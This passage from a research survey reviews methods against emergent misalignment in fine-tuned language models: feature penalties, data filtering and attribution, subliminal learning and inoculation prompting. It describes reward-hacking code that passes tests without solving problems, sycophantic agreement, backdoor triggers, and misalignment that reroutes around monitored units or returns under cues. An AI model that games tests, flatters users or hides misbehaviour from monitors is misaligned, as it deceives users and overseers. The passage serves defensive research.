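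Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to the data instead. Insecure code never states harmful intent, so they think the persona is only a shortcut that the model can do without. When the examples are openly harmful, they think the persona is part of the solution the model learns. Their experiments can't show whether the data or the operation explains the difference, because they used projection on insecure code and subtraction on medical advice. Nadaf's projection worked on openly bad advice, which suggests that the operation matters, but Nadaf used a different model size and trained with LoRA, while the subtraction experiments updated all the weights.

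### Penalizing growth in selected units

A projection removes a feature entirely, including any use the original model made of it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalize only the feature's growth beyond its level in the original model. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 5,900 examples from one domain at a time, such as bad financial, medical or legal advice, or code with vulnerabilities. They used an SAE with about 131,000 units at layer 20 of 32.

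To choose the units, they first trained a misaligned model on bad financial advice and compared it with the original on the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues had used. They kept the 250 units whose average activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most. They then steered both models with each unit. Pushing a unit in the direction its activity had changed should make the original model misbehave, and pushing it the other way should repair the misaligned model. At most about 80 units went on to a last round, which compared them at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers within the 10% limit Wang and colleagues had set. They selected the 20 best units for the final set.

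The training loss adds a penalty to the usual fine-tuning error:

L = L_SFT + λ · average over answer tokens of [ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zⱼ⁰ − zⱼ)² ]

Here z is a unit's activity in the model under training, and z⁰ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The first sum covers units that rise with misalignment, and the second covers units that fall. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a unit in the first sum has an activity of 2 in the frozen copy and 5 in the model under training, it adds (5 − 2)² = 9. If its activity in the model under training is 1 instead, it adds nothing. The model can therefore keep using the feature as much as it did before, which a projection would not allow. The main extra computation at each step is one forward pass through the frozen copy.

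Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers on 29 held-out prompts from 0% to 40%. With λ = 1,000 it was 21%, and with λ = 100,000 it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 avoided most of the incoherence, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%.

The same 20 units also worked in other domains. Averaged over six domains at λ = 13,000, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance in the training domain fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Performance here means giving the bad advice or writing the vulnerable code shown in the training examples, so the models mostly learned the narrow behavior without becoming broadly misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the procedure on a smaller Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter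 Qwen model, and emergent misalignment fell substantially in both.

The effect depended on which units were penalized and in which direction. Penalizing 20 random units had no effect on misalignment, and penalizing the 20 whose activity had changed most gave only part of the reduction. The penalty kept some units from rising and others from falling, and randomly swapping these directions also weakened the effect. Misalignment dropped sharply once the set reached about 13 units, but the three units added just before the drop did little on their own. This fits the earlier evidence that several features carry the behavior together.

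### Comparison with other methods

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty, *BLOCK-EM*, with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering the finished model, and KL regularization, which penalizes drift from the starting model. They ran each method at several strengths in all six domains. At similar levels of performance in the training domain, *BLOCK-EM* reduced misalignment more than any other method. KL regularization typically lost more of that performance for the same reduction in misalignment, perhaps because it penalizes all changes, including those the task needs.

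The comparison is encouraging, but the winning method's developers ran it, and it may favor methods of that kind. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that when the wanted behavior is narrow and the unwanted behavior is its spread to other situations, any method that limits generalization will look good. Model developers usually want the useful part of the training to carry over to new situations. In nine experiments designed with this in mind, CAFT and KL regularization both fell short of the best trade-offs on average. The experiments did not include BLOCK-EM, so it is unclear how well its penalty preserves a skill that has to generalize.

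### Misalignment returns with longer training

All the BLOCK-EM results so far come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, a model trained on bad financial advice for two passes gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. Yet the penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked units had not become active again, and a developer monitoring only those units would have missed the misalignment.

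The researchers considered three explanations. One is that the units might have changed meaning during training, so the penalty no longer acted on the right concepts. The researchers consider this less likely because the SAE still reconstructed the model's activations accurately. This is weak evidence, since reconstruction could remain accurate overall while individual units took on different roles.

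Another possibility was that the layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not constrain, had learned to produce the misalignment themselves. To test this, the researchers froze those layers and repeated the longer training, but the misalignment still returned.

They also used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs. As the relapsed model wrote each new token, they replaced its activation at layer 20 with the original model's activation for the same text. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers still had their altered weights, so those weights alone could not explain the relapse. In a related test, replacing the prompt's activations reduced misalignment more when done before layer 20 than after it. Both results suggest that the misaligned signal was present by layer 20. Neither result identifies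 the signal's direction, because patching replaces the whole activation, including anything the model had learned about finance.

That left the third explanation, that the model had started using other directions at layer 20. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the relapsed model and found new units that could both induce and repair misalignment. The 20 best had an average combined effect of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. They then trained again with a penalty on 100 units drawn from both searches. Misalignment stayed lower than with the original 20 at every stage of training, but the protection was only partly restored. Larger sets generally suppress more misalignment, so a comparison set of 100 units chosen without looking at the relapsed model would have made the test stronger.

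Together, the experiments make rerouting the most likely explanation. Training on the examples still reinforces any change that gets around the penalty, and longer training gives such a change more opportunity to develop. Nadaf cites a similar failure by Chen and colleagues, whose penalty on a single trait direction led the model to represent the trait along other directions.

However, a blocked behavior does not have to return. A model can learn to give bad financial advice without also praising dictators, and whether it does depends on which solution is easier to learn. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much moving the activations toward the persona would reduce the training error. At the start of training on insecure code, this reduced the error somewhat more than it did for secure code, while moving them in a random direction made almost no difference. After they trained all the model's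 weights on insecure code, moving toward the persona no longer reduced the error. The model had learned the task without relying on the persona, and it gave almost no misaligned answers on other topics. After the same kind of training on bad medical advice, the training error still depended on the persona, and about 22% of answers were misaligned. These measurements come from single training runs, but they suggest that a constraint is more likely to last when the task has a good solution that does not use the feature.

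Nadaf's projection continued to prevent misalignment during a second pass through the data. But the model had not learned the bad advice, so the result does not show that a projection would keep preventing misalignment in a model that had.

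## Removing the data that teaches the behavior

Data filtering removes the examples that teach a behavior. Without them, training no longer pushes the model to find a way around a constraint, as it probably did in the *BLOCK-EM* experiments. But those examples are hard to find, and some behaviors come from data that nobody would recognize as bad.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The developer first chooses whether to filter whole documents, training examples or single tokens. A classifier then scores each item for how likely it is to teach the unwanted behavior. The classifier may be a list of suspect words, a small neural network trained on labelled samples, or a large language model with written instructions. The developer sets a threshold and usually deletes documents or examples that score above it. For tokens, the developer can instead leave the text in place and mask the loss, so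 that the model reads the flagged tokens as context but does not learn to predict them.

Two rates describe the classifier's errors. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of good items it flags by mistake. Suppose a developer has 1 million examples, 1% of them harmful, and a classifier with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate:

| | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
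|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Good examples | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 |

The filter cuts the harmful share from 1% to about 0.05%. About two thirds of the examples it removes are good, because good examples outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. Losing 2% of the good data may not matter much, unless the losses fall mainly on one subject. If a lower threshold raised recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 10%, only 100 harmful examples would remain, but the filter would remove 99,000 good ones.

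Whether 500 harmful examples are too many depends on how few can teach the behavior. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A random 5%, about 300 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as the full set, while 1% produced little. But those models were fine-tuned only on bad advice, so 500 bad examples among 970,200 good ones would probably have much less effect.

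### Filtering out knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They first compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The stricter of their two filters removed all the rest, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents, while the other used a classifier to decide which of them to remove.

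The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. When the test did not let the models compare the possible answers, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering outperformed later safeguards most clearly when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains the finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. It soon stopped working even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text.

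Filtering did not stop the models from answering the questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking did, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well against general tendencies as against precise facts. In earlier studies, models pretrained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior, even after safety training. O'Brien's team suggests that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, but don't need precise knowledge to be toxic or comply with harmful requests. Flattery and emergent misalignment are also tendencies, so success at removing facts about viruses is weak evidence that filtering would prevent either tendency.

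Deleting whole documents is also wasteful, since an article on farming may contain just one sentence about vaccines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. They labeled a sample of text using about 600 SAE units that responded to medical topics. A token counted as medical if at least two of these units were unusually active, or if it was next to a medical token and at least one unit was active. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the full training set. They then masked the loss on the medical tokens, and in some runs also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

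When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Replacing tokens left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering left it no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth.

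An attacker needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore the medical knowledge after token replacement as after RMU, a method that trains a finished model to turn its activations on a subject into noise. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU. The researchers also trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model with replaced tokens learned to refuse them about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused medical and ordinary questions at similar rates.

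These results depended on a good classifier. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold can compensate for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, but it makes the model worse at everything else.

### Filtering compared with active suppression

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether a developer could improve on filtering by also training against the removed text. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making that text less probable. This suppresses a body of knowledge during training without targeting a specific internal feature.

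The table gives results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much the error rose relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical text it took to lower each model's error on such text to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | General text | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
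| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | −0.02 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.06 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.06 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.01 | 2.09 million |

RMU damaged medical knowledge the most, but fine-tuning reversed RMU almost as quickly as it reversed filtering alone. Suppression during pretraining took 20 times as much fine-tuning to reverse as filtering alone, and it harmed biology knowledge less than token filtering or RMU did. It may have outperformed RMU because it acts earlier, but the two methods also train the model toward different goals, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing.

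False positives do more harm under active suppression, because the model may learn to do worse on useful text instead of just not learning from it. The protection is also modest in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. On medical questions, the token-filtered model was just as resistant by the end of the longest attack.

Document filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but the tests were different. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, and that score may improve once the model learns the vocabulary and style of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested larger models on specific factual questions.

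### Finding the responsible data after an incident

A developer who discovers misbehavior in a finished model may not know which examples caused it. Training-data attribution estimates how much each example contributed. Let f measure the behavior, for instance the log-probability of a set of harmful answers, and let L(z) be the model's error on training example z. A training step on z moves the weights a small distance along −∇L(z), which changes f in proportion to −∇f · ∇L(z). The influence function refines this estimate by taking the other training examples into account:

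influence(z) = −∇f · **H**⁻¹∇L(z)

**H** is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. It is large in directions where a change in the weights would quickly raise the error on the rest of the data, so its inverse reduces the estimate there. Calculating it exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC or leave **H** out.

Such estimates need to be tested by removing the examples and retraining the model. When Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential 20% of the bad career advice, misaligned answers fell from about 45% to 40%. Removing a random 20% made almost no difference, and removing the least influential 20% raised the rate to nearly 55%. The estimates therefore identified real differences between examples, but filtering helped little because all the remaining examples were bad advice. The rankings also worked best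 on the model that produced them, so a developer cannot simply reuse a ranking from another model.

A cheaper method projects the training data onto a trait's direction **v**. For a prompt x with training answer y, the developer also has the original model write its own answer y′ and computes

score = **v** · (**a**(x, y) − **a**(x, y′))

where **a** is the average activation over an answer. Suppose one training answer measures 5 along the direction for evil and the model's own answer measures 4. The score is only 1, because the model already answers in nearly the same way. An answer that measures 3 gets a higher score if the model's own answer measures 0, because it would teach the model more.

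In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show that this projection score is a simplified estimate of an example's influence on the activity of **v**. They compared it with the full estimate on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models less evil, and the full estimate worked best. Projection was about eight times faster and did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with harmful opinions and medical advice. It was unreliable when the bad data were mistakes in math problems.

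Kowal and colleagues also tried a simpler score, **v** · **a**(x, y), on a real collection of conversations, keeping only the 5% of the data that scored lowest for evil. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full collection, and its evil score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. The effect is small, but the filter removed most of the added harm.

Attribution can also work on preference data. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) studied an unplanned fault in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model obeyed some harmful requests it had previously refused if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For each of 150 such requests, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the pre-DPO model's refusal from the average activation for the post-DPO model's harmful answer. They averaged these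 differences to get a probe, a direction representing the change in behavior. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the activation difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched the probe.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the DPO stage reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing pairs ranked by a gradient method or a language model judge. Scores for mathematics, instruction following and over-refusal did not get worse. Many of the top pairs had the harmful answer labeled as the better one. Swapping the labels reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered the mathematics score. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84%.

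Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, first tested several filtering methods on a problem they had created. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, used each method to remove 6,000 examples, and retrained the model.

| Method of choosing examples | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
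| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence estimates (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations during training | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The activation method removed slightly less of the risky advice than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, which again suggests that some bad examples matter more than others. The judge did best here because the harmful content was obvious from the text.

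A convincing attribution can still be wrong about the cause. Vetter and colleagues traced persona features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written around the same content did. The question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing seems to have mattered as well as the subject.

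### When one example teaches good and bad lessons

Deleting an example also removes anything useful the model could have learned from it. Filtering is therefore not an option when every example contains the unwanted cue, as in some of kh4dien and colleagues' experiments.

Masking individual tokens can sometimes separate the different things a dataset teaches. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, measured how much fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the probability of each token in the answers. They then trained new models with the loss masked on the tokens whose probability had risen most. Emergent misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while masking the same number of random tokens had no effect. In the Llama model, the masked tokens tended to express unwarranted certainty and were less often medical terms. Masking mainly made that model worse at predicting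 the overconfident language, and the model kept more of the medical content. But that content was bad advice, so the experiment does not show that masking would preserve a useful skill.

### Traits spread thinly over the data

Rosser and Lee had much less success removing ordinary habits than removing the risky financial advice. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and looked for the data behind seven behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of them, removing the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did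 not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

Refusal was the exception, which fits Goodfire's success in fixing a fault in refusals. Most of the other behaviors also appeared after training on programming problems alone. Rosser and Lee think that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant character, and that almost any assistant training brings this character out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier copy of the model. They used a small dataset and LoRA, so filtering may have more effect in a full training run.

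In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a realistic pipeline. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, by measuring how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although they found no examples of this behavior in the training data. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs, chosen with Goodfire's probe method, had little effect.

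They traced the increase to the models that had written the answers. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a small one the rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. If model C writes all the preferred answers and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))

DPO therefore moves the student toward whatever distinguishes C from R, including a tendency that can't be seen in any single pair. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the student gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they reversed the labels. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Training only on pairs drawn from a varied pool of models raised sycophancy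 less than half as much as training on the full dataset. A developer can therefore change the cause by choosing different teachers, even when filtering the answers fails.

### Traits passed on by harmless-looking data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and an open Qwen model, and showed that misalignment can spread this way too.

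A stricter content filter does not solve the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased ordinary text, and the researchers checked that the paraphrases were faithful. Students still became up to 19 percentage points more likely to favor the teacher's preferred animal. The effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transmission in eight more kinds of training task after word matching and a language model judge had removed references to the trait, but the results were uneven. In a summarization task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

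Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to a particular method of fine-tuning, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites other work that found it brittle. Most of the evidence comes from teachers and students built on the same model, and results for other pairs are mixed.

Attribution could in principle find the responsible data without relying on its meaning. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) tested this on three models trained on number sequences. Masking the tokens that the attribution method EK-FAC ranked highest removed a significant part of the effect, but the results varied by model and animal. In a Qwen model, for example, masking worked well for dogs but much less well for elephants. Removing whole sequences was less effective, probably because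 the signal lay in a few tokens scattered across many sequences.

Masking the tokens on which teachers with different preferences would have disagreed, about 10% of the data, usually worked better than EK-FAC. But finding them requires building teachers with other preferences for comparison, which is hard for a developer who does not know what trait to look for. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping a record of which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

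## Inoculation prompting, or requesting the unwanted behavior during training

Inoculation prompting keeps every training example and only adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the prompts. The developer drops this request when people use the model. The method therefore suits cases that filtering handles badly, where one example teaches both a useful skill and a bad habit. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed it independently, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

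### Closing the gap before training

One of Wichers and colleagues' programming examples asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and includes a single test with input 10 and correct result 2. The training answer returns 2 for every input, which passes the test without solving the problem. A model fine-tuned on many such answers learns to write them. To inoculate the model, the researchers added an instruction to each training prompt saying that the code should pass the given test and fail on other inputs. The same answer now does what the prompt asks, so a model that follows instructions has to change less to reproduce it.

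In supervised training, the pressure to learn a behavior depends on the gap between how often the training answers show it and how often the model already shows it under the training prompt. Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. Let T* be the behavior's rate in the training answers, Tₛ the original model's rate under the inoculation prompt, and T₀ its rate under an ordinary prompt. Training moves the rate under the inoculation prompt from Tₛ to T*, and a share k of that change carries over to ordinary prompts:

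rate in use after training = T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

Suppose again that the model flatters 20% of the time and the training answers flatter 65% of the time, and let k be 1:

| Flattery under the training prompt, before training | Gap left to learn | Flattery in use, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no inoculation) | 45 points | 65% |
| 50% | 15 points | 35% |
| 65% | 0 points | 20% |
| 80% | −15 points | 5% |

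The earlier tilt formula uses odds instead of percentage points and gives 32% and 10% in the second and fourth rows, but the pattern is the same. In the last row, the prompt overshoots, and training teaches the model to flatter less than it originally did. Wichers and colleagues saw this in one experiment.

The formula also applies to the skill the developer wants. Suppose the original model solves 30% of a set of problems, the training answers are correct for 80%, and the prompt has no effect on skill. With k = 1, the trained model solves 80% in ordinary use. With k = 0.5, it solves only 55%, because half of what it learned depends on the inoculation prompt. If the prompt raises the wanted skill, the model has less to learn from training. In the extreme case, a prompt that asks for everything the examples show would stop the model from learning anything, so a low rate of misbehavior would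 be little evidence that inoculation had worked.

Wichers and colleagues tested the formula by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits. When the answers were playful and brief, a prompt asking for brevity removed almost all the learned brevity and kept almost all the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt had closed the gap for both traits. Warmth and flattery present the same difficulty, because one cannot change without the other. Across 32 measurements of how training changed various traits, k was close to 1, and a little lower for large changes.

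The effect depends on how the model responds to the prompt, as Tan and colleagues showed with a small Qwen model. They first trained it to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob", then trained it on more German answers. When this second stage used a neutral prompt, the model began to speak German as Bob too, but when it used "You are Alice", the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt did not limit the spread of German, because it did not make German more likely. In a second version of the experiment, where Alice wrote in capital letters, the Alice prompt worked less well than a direct request for capitals.

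### Results on small, controlled datasets

Tan and colleagues began with traits that are easy to measure. They took arithmetic problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, so that every example showed both traits. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on other questions with a prompt that asked only for a helpful and concise assistant:

| Training prompt | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
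|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

After training with a neutral prompt, the model showed both traits, Spanish and capitalization. After inoculation against one, it mostly showed only the other, although no training example had shown one without the other. But when the researchers removed the request to be concise from the test prompt, the share of answers in capitalized English fell from 75% to 35%. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the capitalization that the model was supposed to learn.

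The method also works when the two traits appear in different examples. After training on an even mixture of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish training examples included a request for Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

They mainly applied inoculation to emergent misalignment, using three datasets that cause it in GPT-4.1: insecure code, reward hacks on harmless tasks, and statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced misaligned answers for all three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behavior and wrote insecure code without the prompt. They did about as well on general knowledge and reasoning tests as models fine-tuned without inoculation.

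Single words in the prompt made a difference. Prompts containing "malicious" almost eliminated the misalignment, while "You are evil" reduced it much less. A control prompt closely resembled a successful one but did not mention the errors in the code. It had no effect, so the protection does not come merely from changing the prompt between training and use.

Tan and colleagues also tried the method against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a behavior on. Their training data had 6,000 requests with a trigger, each answered with insecure code, and 6,000 without it, each answered with secure code. Ordinary training on this data produced a model that was misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. They then added to every example a prompt saying that the assistant was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token. After training with this prompt, the trigger largely stopped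 working, even though the prompt neither named the trigger nor identified the poisoned examples. Prompts that did not mention any trigger were much less effective.

Wichers and colleagues focused on whether the model still learns something useful. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on programming answers that all used the cheat described above. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the fine-tuned model solved more problems correctly than the original, presumably because it can learn Python syntax and how to respond to a request even from answers that cheat. When half the training answers were correct, every inoculation prompt they tried produced a better model than the original. Training on the unmodified prompts and adding a request for general solutions only at test time worked less well.

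To test the method on sycophancy, researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 examples in which a user correctly proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the response praises the user before working through the problem. A model trained on this data also agrees with users who are wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this mistaken agreement, both on these problems and on unfamiliar tasks, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the original task. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt far less effective. Prompts that asked for praise reduced how much the model praised users, but it still agreed with their mistakes. A developer who describes the unwanted behavior inaccurately may therefore inoculate against the wrong part of it.

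According to the gap formula, prompts that elicit more of the behavior from the original model should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found this tendency in four settings, with correlations of 0.57 for cheating on tests, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. A developer can therefore compare prompts before training by measuring how much of the behavior each one elicits. The correlations probably overstate how well elicitation identifies the best prompt, because the comparison included neutral and irrelevant prompts, which elicit little and protect little. Among sycophancy prompts that elicited the behavior strongly, some protected well and others hardly at all. In Qwen2-7B, none of the prompts elicited cheating, yet several protected against it.

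Adding an inoculation prompt to clean data did little harm in most tests, though it made one model worse at following instructions. In preliminary experiments, longer training weakened the protection in two settings. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to produce the unwanted behavior when prompted to.

### Misbehavior that returns with the training context

That last result illustrates the main objection, that inoculation may tie the behavior to a context without removing it. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that their inoculated models became misaligned again under prompts such as "You are evil", and even under "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment and found it after three remedies.

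The first remedy was to dilute the bad data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations, then asked the usual test questions both normally and with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The second remedy was the further training on good conversations described earlier. The table also includes the educational version of the insecure code, whose cue was a mention of preparing material for a class.

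| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, educational insecure code | Near 0% | 7.1% |

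Conditional misalignment varies a great deal with the model and the remedy. Diluting the insecure code barely helped GPT-4o when the cue was present, as cutting its share from 90% to 20% lowered the misalignment rate by less than three points. Later training on good examples worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41% with the cue. That is about ten times the rate without the cue, but it is still small, and it came mainly from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o also showed little conditional misalignment after training on the educational code, only 0.3%.

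A cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, and when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so a developer who did not know about the recipes would have had little reason to test the model with questions about the sea.

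According to the researchers, fine-tuning can reduce the training error by shifting the model's general tendencies or by teaching it a tendency that depends on features of the prompt, such as a code template. Mixing good examples into the data penalizes the general shift but still allows the prompt-dependent tendency. When such features are present, the misbehavior is as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment and extends to subjects unrelated to the training data.

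Inoculation prompting, the third remedy, adds a conspicuous feature to every training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models became misaligned again under several harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did so. This matters more than the return of misalignment under the inoculation prompt itself, because that prompt explicitly asks for malice, while a company might well include a similar harmless instruction in its own product.

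In the most extreme case, a dataset combined about 3,000 ordinary answers with 90 that matched details of Hitler's biography, and the questions for those 90 shared an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question included that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona disappeared or became very rare in most of them, and only one run failed outright. When the inoculation prompt was added back, the successful models identified as Hitler almost every time, far more often than models trained without inoculation. Some also identified as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The effect on general misalignment was milder. Without inoculation, 11% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% with it and 13% when the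 prompt was added back. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to the original brought it back.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the gap account. If a prompt closed the gap completely before training, the model would have nothing to learn in any context. But the trained models did learn something, because they misbehaved under prompts that did not make the original model misbehave. The prompt probably closes only part of the gap and gives the model an easy way to learn the rest, by linking the behavior to the prompt.

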